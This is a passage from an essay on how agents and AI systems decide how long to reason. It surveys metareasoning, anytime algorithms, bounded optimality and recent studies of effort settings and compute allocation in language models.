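Externalism also gives an agent no way to tell whether it is stopping at the right time. An overconfident agent that stops too soon may feel just as sure as one that stops when it should.

A similar regress arises for people who are unsure what morality requires. They could adopt a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, but they might be unsure about that rule too. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney argues that this regress forces us to accept a form of externalism, in which at least one norm applies to everyone regardless of their beliefs about norms. That norm can be as simple as doing what you believe you ought to do. For an agent deciding how long to think, the equivalent would be to stop when it believes it ought to stop. An agent with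 poor judgment could follow this norm perfectly and still stop at the wrong time.

### Standards and procedures

Much of the disagreement comes from wanting two different things from a theory of stopping: a standard for judging whether a decision is rational, and a procedure that an agent can use to reach one. "Buy shares that will rise in price" is a good standard for judging investments afterwards, but investors can't use it to choose shares because they don't know which ones will rise. A chess program can follow the procedure "think for 30 seconds, then play the best move found", but we need a separate standard to judge whether 30 seconds is a good limit.

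Level separation and Weatherson's externalism are standards, so an agent's inability to apply them before acting is not an objection to them. Thorstad makes this explicit for his own theory. He holds that a rational action maximizes expected utility, but that calculating expected utilities is often a poor way to choose one. Elster's satisficing is a procedure, so showing that it is a good one requires a standard. Simon's procedural rationality is a standard that judges actions by the procedures that produced them.

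The regress returns if an agent must apply the standard before it may use the procedure. *Should you look before you leap*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes the same difficulty in ethics as the "Guidance Regress Problem". If morality can guide people only if it tells them what to do when they are uncertain, they need a rule for acting when they are unsure what is right, another for when they are unsure about that rule, and so on, apparently without limit. None of the theories of stopping can guide an agent at every level either, so it has to begin with a top-level procedure, an outermost rule that it uses without having compared it with alternatives.

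Someone else can still make that comparison. The chess program's designer could replay a thousand past positions with limits of 20, 30 and 40 seconds and install the one that gave the best results. The program would then follow a well-chosen limit without comparing limits itself. Nobody would have compared the designer's testing procedure with alternatives, but the tests could still show that 40 seconds works better than 30.

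## How AI programs control their own reasoning

AI systems usually deal with the regress by following a rule that someone else chose, such as a chess program's tested time limit. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, observed that most systems relied on well-chosen defaults at the first or second level of reasoning about their own reasoning. He added that stopping at one level decides all the higher levels at once. For example, a program that uses a formula to set its thinking time has in effect also decided not to look for a better formula. AI researchers have set this default at different levels, and some have worked much harder than others to choose it well.

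### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Many algorithms produce nothing useful until they finish, so a program that uses them can't choose when to stop. An anytime algorithm, a term Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced in 1988, returns an answer however much time it gets. *Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming* (Boddy, 1991) presents one for the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Horvitz and Breese also wanted such algorithms never to give a worse answer with more time, and to give only a slightly worse one with slightly less.

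To decide when to stop, the program also needs a measure of how quickly its answers tend to improve. Dean and Boddy called this a performance profile. It gives the expected quality of the answer after each amount of time, and a designer can estimate it by running the algorithm on many sample problems. Horvitz added probabilities, so a profile can also show how likely the answer is to be unusually good or bad after a given time.

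Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and Control of Anytime Algorithms*, let the program check its progress as it runs. Because the program may have to pause to judge how good its answer is, they calculated a monitoring policy. Given the answer's current quality and the time elapsed, the policy specifies how much longer to run and whether to check again afterward or stop. The calculation works backward from the end, as in the Bellman equation, and subtracts a penalty for each check.

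Suppose a delivery van waits while a program plans its route, and each minute of waiting costs $2. After one minute, the route is equally likely to be worth $5 or $10. A second minute turns a $5 route into a $10 one, but can't improve a $10 route. Always stopping after one minute yields an average of $5.50, net of waiting costs, and always running for two yields $6. A program that checks the route after one minute, and continues only if it is poor, averages $7 before the cost of checking. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than $1.

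The van's program decides when to stop, but it takes its performance profile as given. A profile based on city deliveries might be misleading in the countryside. In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) objected that existing methods needed a lot of work in advance, which made them less practical and less accurate. Their program needs no profile because it predicts its future progress while working on the current problem, though someone still has to choose the prediction method.

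Deciding when to stop is more complicated when a system contains several anytime algorithms. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys this case. A robot might first identify the objects in a camera image and then plan a path around them. More time for the image leaves less for the path, but a carefully planned path is useless if the robot has mistaken a wall for a doorway. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1993 result showing that the work of dividing the time grows only in proportion to the size of the system if the algorithms feed into one another in a tree with a limited number of branches at each point.

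### Dividing time between planning and execution

A program can also spend some of its time looking for a faster way to solve its problem. Horvitz and Breese called this "solution planning" and called solving the problem "execution." Planning makes execution more efficient but delays the answer.

In one version of their model, with its constants set to 1, a program that plans for p units of time and executes for x units reaches a quality of 1 − 1/((1 + p)x). Suppose each unit of delay costs 0.01, and working out how to divide the time takes s units. The net value is then

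u = 1 − 1/((1 + p)x) − 0.01(p + x + s).

At the best division, a little more planning or execution would improve the answer at a rate of 0.01 per unit, which exactly offsets the delay. This happens when x = 1 + p and x³ = 100, so the program should plan for about 3.64 units and execute for about 4.64. The net value is then 0.871, before subtracting the cost of s. Without planning, the program should execute for 10 units, for a net value of 0.80.

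The gain of 0.071 offsets about 7.1 units of delay. If the program can work out the division in less time than that, the extra level of reasoning is worthwhile. The table shows how this limit changes with the penalty for delay.

| Cost per unit of delay | Planning | Execution | Net value with planning | Net value without planning | Most time worth spending on the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
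| 0.001 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 0.971 | 0.937 | 34.2 |
| 0.01 | 3.64 | 4.64 | 0.871 | 0.800 | 7.1 |
| 0.04 | 1.92 | 2.92 | 0.689 | 0.600 | 2.2 |

Planning helps most in the last row, but each unit of delay does so much harm that the program has little time to decide how much to plan.

The same approach works when an answer has to reach a fixed standard as soon as possible. Suppose the quality after x seconds of execution is 1 − e^(−kx), and the program needs a quality of 0.95. If k is 0.1, this takes about 30 seconds. If each second of planning raises k by another 0.1, the program should plan for about 4.5 seconds and execute for about 5.5, finishing in about 10 seconds.

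Horvitz and Breese described dividing the time as a level of analysis above metareasoning. As in their stopping model, this calculation uses a constant amount of resources, so it lowers the net value without changing the best division. But the program has to do the calculation to get the 0.871 value of planning, so it can't use that figure to decide whether the calculation is worthwhile. A designer who knows what kinds of problems to expect can decide that in advance.

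### Treating computations as actions

An agent that can run many different computations has to choose which to run and when to stop. AI researchers often describe this choice as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in stages. At each stage the agent is in some state and chooses an action. The state and action determine its reward and the probability of each possible next state. *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms* (Carlin and Zilberstein, 2011) notes that monitoring a decision procedure also fits this model.

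In Hay and colleagues' version, the actions are computations, and the agent's state is the record of every result so far. Each computation adds a result to the record and incurs a fixed penalty. The agent can also stop and make its base-level decision, which is the choice of an action in the world. It then receives the expected utility of the action that looks best given the record. A solution is a policy that specifies, for every possible record, whether to stop or which computation to run next.

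Suppose an agent must choose among five options with unknown success rates and can run up to 24 simulations first. If it counts the successes and failures for each option, there are about 131 million possible records of the results. Once the agent stops simulating, it only has to compare five numbers. But to plan its simulations optimally, it would have to solve a decision process covering all those records. Doing that for a single choice could easily take more effort than the better choice is worth.

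Hay and colleagues showed that an agent can't always find the best computation by scoring each one without considering its other options and running the one with the highest score. In their example, option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Examining either option to learn its value subtracts 0.2 from the agent's result. If a third option is known to be worth −2, the agent should examine A first. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should examine B first. The third option provides no information about A or B, but it changes what the agent would do after a disappointing result.

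Some shortcuts also solve the wrong problem. Programs for the board game Go had chosen which moves to simulate by using rules for bandit problems, where every trial has a real payoff and options that look bad are best avoided. Simulating a doubtful move only takes time, and it may be useful. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues designed approximate rules for choosing simulations, which outperformed the bandit rules both in Go and in single decisions.

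### Exact metareasoning and its cost

In Hay and colleagues' model, the world does not change while the agent thinks. But a Mars rover may have to decide what to do as a sandstorm approaches. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that alternate between planning and acting in a world that may change while they plan. At each step, the agent either takes the action its planner currently recommends or lets the planner run a little longer. To choose well, the agent must consider the state of both the world and the planner.

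Lin and colleagues proved that exact metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to completion. If the planner needs n steps, exact metareasoning needs at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists usually welcome such a result because many problems get harder exponentially. But if the planner needs a million steps, even n² is a trillion. The result is an upper limit, so metareasoning may take fewer steps.

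Even so, Lin and colleagues considered exact metareasoning "utterly impractical". It takes enough work that the agent would have to decide how to divide its time between metareasoning and planning, which starts the regress. The method in their proof runs the planner until it finishes, and by then the rover has its plan and no longer needs to know whether planning was worthwhile. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will progress.

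One practical program used a planner that keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action and lowers these limits as it runs. The program used the myopic rule and assumed that the next round of planning would lower a limit by no more than the last round had. The computation needed to decide whether to think therefore grew only in proportion to the number of available actions.

Lin and colleagues tested the metareasoning program on a simulated agent crossing a windy grid of 100 by 100 squares. In one set of trials, the agent's initial rule of thumb had an expected cost of 1,089, compared with 103.9 for the best possible plan. The program did better than every fixed schedule of thinking and acting, including the best one they could find for each setting. In another test, thinking at the starting point cost about ten times as much as thinking elsewhere, and the program quickly moved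 the agent away before thinking more.

The metareasoning program did badly when the wind could blow the agent away from its goal while it was thinking. The best strategy there was to think very little, and a simple rule of planning for one to three rounds at the start and then acting was nearly optimal. The metareasoning program did well in many runs, but in others the wind carried the agent to a square it had never visited. The program had no record of how planning had helped there, so it planned again, and the wind carried the agent to another unfamiliar square. When the researchers added winds that could carry a lost agent back toward the goal, the program did much better.

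In Lin and colleagues' experiments, looking further ahead than the myopic rule led to poor performance. Each prediction about planning was approximate, and the errors accumulated when the program based further predictions on it. A more sophisticated rule can therefore do worse than the myopic one if the agent can't predict the effects of its own planning accurately enough.

### Learning which computations to run

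Callaway and colleagues moved much of the metareasoning into a training period. They began with two limits on the value of a computation before subtracting its cost. If thinking never makes decisions worse on average, that value is at least the gain from acting right after the computation, which is the gain used in the myopic rule, and at most the value of perfect information.

Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates where the true value lies between these limits. It uses the formula

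w₁ × (gain from acting after this computation) + w₂ × (gain from knowing everything) + w₃ × (gain from knowing everything about the part of the problem this computation concerns) − w₄ × (cost of one computation).

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because the agent may run more computations later. During training, the program tries different weights on many simulated decisions and uses a statistical model of the results to choose which weights to try next. After training, the agent calculates the formula's value for each available computation, runs the one with the highest value, and stops when no value is positive.

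Callaway and colleagues also fitted a similar formula to the exact value of thinking in a simple prediction task. When each computation deducted 0.001 points, the best fit relied mostly on the value of perfect information and multiplied the penalty by 4.5. When each deducted 0.1, the formula reduced to the myopic rule. This makes sense because looking only one step ahead loses nothing when only one computation is worth doing.

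In choices among two to five options, the trained program averaged 0.6535 points, or 99.1 percent of the best possible score. The myopic rule averaged 0.60, and a program that always thought as much as it could averaged 0.20. The blinkered policy scored slightly higher than the trained program, at 0.6559, but is harder to apply to large problems. In small planning problems, where the agent chose a path through a branching tree, the trained program reached 98.4 percent of the best possible score. For larger trees, computing the best policy for comparison would have taken well over six hours.

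These scores don't include the time the program spent choosing computations. Callaway and colleagues counted that time in a simulation of the tornado problem. An official has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate, and loses 1 point for each evacuation and 20 points for each badly hit city that wasn't evacuated. A weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 24 hours. The trained program needed a few thousandths of a second to choose which city to simulate next. Even when the researchers allowed 3.6 seconds for each choice, the official had time for at most one fewer simulation. The program's choices led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities.

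The comparison still leaves out training, which took at least 10,000 practice decisions in the test with two to five options. Callaway and colleagues recommend the method for problems that recur often enough to justify this training. They acknowledge that it requires an exact model of how each computation changes the agent's beliefs. The trained program uses that model and the formula without checking either.

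### Learning when and where to think

*Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) combines learning with the changing environments that Lin and colleagues had studied. In one example, a robot crossing a radioactive area absorbs radiation both while thinking and while moving, so it should do most of its planning in safer places.

Budd and colleagues trained a neural network to control when a robot plans and when it acts. At each step, the network either runs the robot's planner for a fixed period or has the robot take the planner's recommended action. It can also adjust the planner to favor either speed or quality. It bases these choices on a summary of the problem, the robot's situation and the planner's progress. They trained the network on 10,000 simulated problems and tested it on 1,000 others. Because it had learned during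 training how the planner was likely to perform, it could make each choice with little computation.

A method's excess cost is the amount by which its total cost exceeded that of a perfect plan obtained without any thinking. In the radiation test, Lin and colleagues' method had 2.4 times as much excess cost as the new one, and a learned method that could plan only at the start had 2.9 times as much. In one run, the robot planned for four periods at the start, then waited until it reached an area with little radiation before planning for longer. It planned for only one more period on the rest of its route of about 80 steps. Lin and colleagues' method considers the cost of thinking in the robot's current position, but its myopic rule doesn't account for the possibility that thinking will cost less later.

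In a second test, a vehicle raced toward one of two finish lines. The nearer one might be blocked, and the vehicle could find out only by going there. Carefully planning a route to the other finish line would waste time if the way to the nearer one was clear. The learned controller spent more time planning when the way was blocked, and analysis of those runs showed that it planned after the vehicle had reached the obstacle. Compared with the learned controller, Lin and colleagues' method had 37 percent more excess cost, and the best fixed ratio of planning to acting had 51 percent more.

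The controller can choose when to run the planner, but it can't send the robot to a better place to plan, such as a safe area off its route. The method also depends on training problems that resemble the ones the robot will face. Budd and colleagues assumed that such problems were available, that the planner had an accurate model of the robot's surroundings, and that a designer could choose a suitable summary for the controller.

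### Bounded optimality

In all these methods, a designer does some of the metareasoning before the agent starts work. Russell and Subramanian made this division of labor the basis of a general standard, bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better on average in its environment. If V(l, M, E) is the average utility that program l achieves on machine M in the range of environments E, the best program is

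l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that M can run.

Here argmax means the program for which V is highest. Good's type II rationality applies to each decision separately, and Russell and Subramanian objected that there may be no program that meets this standard, whereas some program always meets theirs. For example, only a finite number of chess programs can fit on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, so at least one of them must have the best average results under tournament rules.

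Russell and Subramanian showed how to find the best program for a simple kind of machine. In their main example, the machine must read the zip code on each letter and sort the letter into a bin before the next one arrives. Its program is a list of reading procedures, each with a known running time and accuracy. The machine runs them in order until the next letter arrives, then uses the result of the most accurate procedure it has finished.

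Suppose a mail-sorting machine must finish each letter before the next one arrives, which is equally likely to happen at any moment in the next 10 seconds. It has a fast procedure that takes 1 second and is right half the time, and a slow one that takes 5 seconds and is right 90 percent of the time. If an unread letter is worth nothing, either procedure alone sorts 45 percent of letters correctly. Running the fast one and then the slow one sorts 61 percent correctly, because the machine has a rough answer after 1 second and a more reliable one after 6. The machine doesn't have to decide how long to spend on each letter, because the order of the procedures already accounts for the uncertain deadline.

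In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, the best list of procedures did about 7 percent better than the best single procedure at the most productive arrival rate, with no extra hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. If the deadline is known in advance, however, the program needs only the most accurate procedure that finishes in time.

They also described a program for cases in which the designer doesn't know what deadlines to expect. It runs the best procedure for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, keeping the best answer. On a machine four times as fast, its answer at the deadline is always at least as good as that of a program designed for that deadline. This is because, for a deadline of t seconds, some procedure in the series has a limit of at least t but less than 2t seconds, and running all the procedures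 up to and including that one takes less than 4t seconds on the original machine. The program doesn't have to choose a thinking time, but it needs the faster machine to guarantee this result. It also needs a signal when the deadline arrives or a test for whether its answer is good enough.

### Whether the designer inherits the regress

The best argument that bounded optimality ends the regress is that it counts all of the agent's thinking. In the series P, F(P), F²(P), each problem leaves out the resources used to solve it, whereas V(l, M, E) includes everything the program does while running. If a program spends a second considering how long to think, it acts a second later, and its results reflect the delay. The same is true if it spends another second considering whether the first was well spent. We can therefore compare a program that reflects on its thinking at five levels with one that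 doesn't reflect at all by their results. No higher level remains for the agent to consider, and we don't have to ask whether a series of recommendations converges.

But V(l, M, E) doesn't include the effort of finding the program. A designer has to decide which environments to plan for, which kinds of programs to consider and how long to search. Russell and Subramanian could solve the problem for lists of ready-made procedures, but said they were "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. A designer with limited time has to either settle for a good enough program or weigh the benefit of further search against the effort it takes, which is F(P) again with the designer in place of the agent.

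Both arguments are sound, because they concern different parts of the regress. A bounded-optimal agent escapes the regress because it acts without first working through an endless series of decisions. The designer must still justify the choice of program, but this is usually easier than the agent's problem, because the designer can work without the agent's deadlines, test programs on sample problems and spread the cost over every decision the chosen program makes. If finding a better program costs $50,000 and the program saves a tenth of a cent per decision, the search pays for itself after 50 million decisions.

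Testing also gives the designer some protection against errors. Russell and Subramanian considered a designer who uses examples to learn procedures for reading zip codes and to estimate how accurate each one is. If each learned procedure is within 2 percentage points of the best one with the same running time, and each accuracy estimate is within 1 point of the truth, the resulting program is at most 4 points worse than the best possible one. The designer can be confident of this as long as future letters resemble the examples.

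This advantage shrinks when the agent itself has to keep learning. In the mail-sorting example, learning happened outside the agent, before it started work. Russell and Subramanian noted that an agent that learns on the job may have no stable best design, and may have to rewrite itself as its program becomes obsolete. It would then have to decide how much time to spend on redesign, and would have fewer chances to test a new design before using it.

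## How language models divide their thinking

A company that trains a language model is in much the same position as Russell and Subramanian's designer. It can test the model on many problems before release and build in a way of deciding how long to reason. How long the model reasons about a request then depends on its training and on the settings users choose to suit their work. Some systems also use a router, a separate program that reads each request and assigns it an amount of computation.

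### Effort settings and token caps

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers choose how hard a model works from a short list of levels. *Effort*, a page in Anthropic's developer guide, lists five: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The default is high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same five levels for that model. OpenAI also offers them for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which defaults to medium, and adds a sixth level, none, for GPT-6.1 Terra.

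An effort level is a looser control than a budget. Anthropic calls it a "behavioral signal", and at low effort its models still reason about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than they would at high effort. They also make fewer and shorter tool calls, which are requests to another program, for example to search the web or run code. When its instructions are long, Haiku 5.5 is also more likely at low effort to skip a search, leave out a check or stop early.

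Anthropic lets developers set a strict cap on the total tokens in a response, including both reasoning and reply. If the reasoning uses most of them, the reply may be cut off partway through. GPT-6 Astra has a fixed ceiling of 128,000 output tokens. These caps apply to single requests. An agent that uses tools makes a series of requests, so according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the cap does not limit how many tokens it uses on the whole task.

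Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, has a separate limit for reasoning, called a thinking budget. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) ran it with a budget of 0 tokens, which turned reasoning off, and with a budget of 24,576.

Within such limits, the model usually determines how much to reason. Anthropic says that Claude weighs the complexity of each request and decides whether reasoning would improve the answer. It may answer a simple factual question immediately and reason at length about a difficult bug. Users can influence how much it reasons by adding an instruction such as "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message.

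Someone still has to choose the effort level. Anthropic advises developers to run an "effort sweep", trying several levels on their own tasks and comparing the results. It recommends a new sweep for each new model, because the same level can produce different amounts of reasoning in different models. For Fable 5.2, it says that high effort gives most of the gain in capability, and that max often gives only a small improvement over xhigh at a higher cost. A sweep can also reveal tasks on which more reasoning makes the answers worse.

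### Rewarding reasoning for what it adds

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to reason only as much as was useful. They adapted Russell and Wefald's value of computation into a reward for each piece of reasoning. If x is a question, y its correct answer and z the reasoning the model writes, the reward is

R = ln P(y | x, z) − ln P(y | x) − γ × (length of z).

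Here P(y | x, z) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing the reasoning, P(y | x) is the probability that it does so without reasoning, and γ is a penalty per token.

Suppose the penalty is 0.005 per token. On a hard question, 100 tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a correct answer from 20 to 80 percent. The gain is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the penalty is 0.5, so the reward is 0.89. If the model takes 250 tokens to reach the same 80 percent, the reward falls to 0.14. On an easy question, 100 tokens raise the chance from 90 to 99 percent. The gain is only about 0.10, so the reward is −0.40.

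In training, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question. De Sabbata and colleagues calculated the reward for each piece and discarded those that scored below the average for that question. They then trained the original model to imitate the rest, used the improved model to write new reasoning, and repeated the process for five rounds. The questions came from public tests of school science, common sense, arithmetic and logical deduction.

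The table compares the results with those of STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on reasoning of any length that reached the correct answer. The models are two versions of Meta's Llama, one with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and one with 8 billion.

| Model | Training method | Accuracy (rescaled) | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
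| Llama, 3 billion | Value minus length | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama, 8 billion | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Value minus length | 63.5% | 146 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, but the new method clearly used fewer tokens, 23 percent fewer for the smaller model and 32 percent fewer for the larger.

A model could achieve this by reasoning less about everything. To test for that, De Sabbata and colleagues separated easy questions, which a model could answer without reasoning, from hard ones, which it could not. With the new reward, the smaller model used 50 percent fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34 percent fewer under STaR, so it had become better at adjusting to difficulty. The larger model used 36 percent fewer under both methods, so the new reward shortened its reasoning without making it more sensitive to difficulty.

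The training procedure also uses the value of computation in a weaker way than the formula suggests. For any one question, the term for answering without reasoning is the same for all four pieces of reasoning, so it cancels out when the researchers compare each piece with the average. Training can therefore reinforce a piece with a negative reward if the other three did worse. The model learns to write the best of the reasoning it already tends to produce, but the comparison does not directly test whether it should have skipped reasoning.

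### Putting a price on computation

A company that answers thousands of questions may care more about its total spending than about any single answer. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for how to divide computation among questions to get the highest average accuracy within an average budget. They count computation in complete answers. The model answers each question one or more times, and the system returns the most common answer.

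The budget makes this difficult because every extra answer to one question leaves less for the others. Zhai and colleagues replaced the budget with a price per answer, λ. Mathematicians call such a price a Lagrange multiplier, and use it to turn a problem with a shared limit into separate problems. For each question, the system chooses the number of answers b that maximizes

accuracy with b answers − λb.

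If the total amount of thinking is over the budget, the system raises the penalty on thinking and chooses again, and if the total is under, it lowers the penalty.

Suppose the system has three questions and can generate one, four or eight answers to each. The table gives its chance of being right.

| Question | 1 answer | 4 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Medium | 50% | 74% | 86% |
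| Very hard | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the system subtracts 5 percentage points for each answer it generates, one answer to the medium question has a net value of 50 − 5 = 45 points. Four answers have a net value of 74 − 20 = 54, and eight have a net value of 86 − 40 = 46, so the system generates four. It generates only one answer to the easy question, which it will probably get right anyway, and one to the very hard question, where more answers don't help. The total is six answers, an average of two per question.

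If the penalty falls to 2 points, the medium question gets eight answers and the average rises to 3.3 answers per question. If the penalty rises to 10 points, every question gets one answer. A penalty of 5 points therefore suits a budget of two answers per question, and the average accuracy is 58 percent. Generating two answers to every question would leave accuracy at about 50 percent, because there is no majority when two answers differ.

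When the system has only a few options, this method does not always find the exact optimum, although Zhai and colleagues state that it does. If the budget in the example were nine answers, the best division would be four each for the easy and medium questions and one for the very hard question, but no penalty per answer produces that division. With a penalty slightly below 3 points, the system generates ten answers, which is too many, and with a penalty of 3 points or slightly more, it generates six. With thousands of questions, the loss would be negligible.

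The method also requires the accuracy figures in the table, which a real system doesn't have for a new question. Zhai and colleagues estimated them for 200 competition mathematics problems and 200 grade-school word problems by generating 48 answers to each question. They used these estimates to find the best allocation, then trained a small program to predict it from easily obtained information, such as the question's length, whether it contains fractions, and a measure of the model's uncertainty from a single call. This program is a router because it sets the amount of computation before the model starts on its answer.

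With a budget of three answers per competition question, the language model DeepSeek-V3 reached 57.5 percent accuracy using the router. Perfect knowledge of the best allocation would have given 58.6 percent. Distributing about three answers per question at random gave 53.4 percent, about 4 points less than the router. The router had a similar advantage over random distribution with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. Because the available options jumped from two answers to four, treating all questions equally meant giving each one two answers, which is no better than one. This gave 51.7 percent, a comparison that is too favorable to the router.

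In the main experiments, the router chose the best number of answers for at least 91 percent of questions. In another test that combined the competition results of all three models, it did so for 82 percent. A program that gave every question a single answer would have chosen the best number about 75 percent of the time in that test. The router is therefore useful mainly for finding the minority of questions on which extra answers help.

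Lowering an effort setting resembles raising the minimum gain needed to justify more computation. When that minimum rises, a system following Zhai and colleagues' rule uses less computation overall but still uses more where the gain is large enough. Claude similarly reasons less at low effort but still reasons about hard problems. A token cap, by contrast, stops the model at the same point however useful the next token would be.

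### Choosing a mode with the first token

In *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026), the model chooses how much to reason as part of its own response, without a separate router. Its first token is NoThink for answering as quickly as possible, Short for brief reasoning, or Long for extended reasoning, and it then works in that mode.

The researchers trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on competition mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model generates eight responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A wrong answer earns 0, and a response that doesn't begin with one of the three words earns −0.5. A correct answer in Long mode always earns 1. In the other two modes, the reward for a correct answer starts higher and shrinks as the response gets longer. A correct response of 256 tokens earns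 1.25 in NoThink mode and 1.18 in Short mode. The rewards for NoThink and Short are equal at about 800 tokens, and those for Short and Long are equal at about 3,000.

These rewards alone might encourage the model to begin with Short for the bonus and then reason at length. To prevent this, Kassenaar and colleagues set a cap of 1,024 tokens for NoThink and 3,000 for Short, and counted any response over its cap as wrong. They also forced the model to use all three modes early in training and later adjusted the training signal against any mode it was using too often. Otherwise, training would reinforce a mode with a slight advantage, and the model would use it more and more until it stopped using the others.

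After training, the model answered 78.2 percent of a separate set of 500 competition problems correctly, compared with 79.6 percent before. Its average response length fell 41 percent, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. It mostly used NoThink for the easiest problems and Long for the hardest, although it was never given their difficulty ratings. Average response length fell 76 percent on grade-school problems but only 12 percent on AIME, a difficult competition for high-school students, where the model used Long for nearly all the problems.

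The method failed in an earlier experiment on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model had only the Short and Long modes, and within 30 to 50 training steps it was using just one of them. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens, and more reasoning rarely fixed a failed attempt. Because thinking longer made almost no difference, training did not reward the model for learning when to do it.

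### Dividing one budget among several questions

An agent may have to divide its budget among several jobs, such as fixing different bugs in a piece of software. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested this skill with exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The model saw all the questions and their point values at the start and had one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could work in any order, skip questions and return to earlier ones. When the reasoning ended, the researchers asked for its final answers, which did not count toward the budget.

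They tested seven models: two small DeepSeek-R1 models, three Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. The table shows how the number of tokens a model used on a question correlated with three features of the question. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the questions by tokens gives the same order as ranking them by the feature, −1 means it gives the exact reverse, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship.

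| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models tended to work through the questions in the order given and thought less about later ones, especially in longer exams. They gave little weight to point values. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models did substantial work on 80 percent of the questions in the shortest exams but 40 percent in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did so on 23 percent of the questions in the longest exams.

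Some of this pattern would appear in any model that worked through the exam in order until its tokens ran out. Working in order is also harmless if the early questions are good ones to attempt. Fan and colleagues therefore checked which questions offered the most points per token, based on how each model performed when it answered each question alone with up to 40,960 tokens. In one set of ten-question exams, the models' choices matched the best questions 59 percent of the time, no better than chance, and the earliest questions 76 percent of the time. The models spent about a third of their reasoning on questions they had answered incorrectly even with the larger budget.

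In a more direct test, the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points, so it made sense to start near the end. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still worked mostly in order, and they scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. The other five models' scores changed little on average. Qwen3-32B tended to work backward through these exams.

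Telling the models to plan how they would divide the budget helped them reach more questions. In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on 54 percent of the questions, up from 40 percent without the instruction. The share rose from 23 to 33 percent for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and stayed about the same for DeepSeek-V4 Pro. But planning did not lead the models to focus on the more valuable questions. Among the five smaller models, the correlation between effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Suggesting that they could skip questions helped less, and suggesting that they recheck their answers did not help.

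Fan and colleagues also gave each question an equal share of the budget and had the models solve it separately. Compared with this equal split, sharing one budget raised scores by an average of 2.6 points with five questions but lowered them by 5 points with 20, where every model did worse. Solving questions separately also keeps them from interfering with one another, so poor division of the budget may explain only part of the difference. Still, a developer with 20 questions would have done better to divide the budget equally than to let any of these models do it.

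### Planning the whole budget in advance

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta asked models for a complete plan before any work began, whereas the models in the exam study could change course as they worked. They first had each model solve problems one at a time, and recorded which it got right and how many tokens it used. They then gave the model a set of about 30 of these problems and a budget equal to half the tokens it had used on them. The model had to choose which problems to attempt, put them in order and assign tokens to each.

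The study covered 20 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and specialist subjects. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta scored each plan against the earlier records, without having the model solve the problems again. A score of 0 matches attempting the problems in random order, and 1 matches the best possible result with full knowledge of the records. If random order yields 8 points and the best plan yields 14, a plan that yields 11 scores 0.5.

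Every plan received two scores. The lenient rule ignored the plan's token assignments and deducted the tokens the model had previously used on each problem until the budget ran out. The average score under this rule was 0.10, only slightly better than random order. The strict rule deducted the full number of tokens the plan assigned, and gave a point for a problem only if that number was at least what the model had previously used. The average score under this rule was −0.60. The plans missed half of the attainable points under the lenient rule and 88 percent under the strict one.

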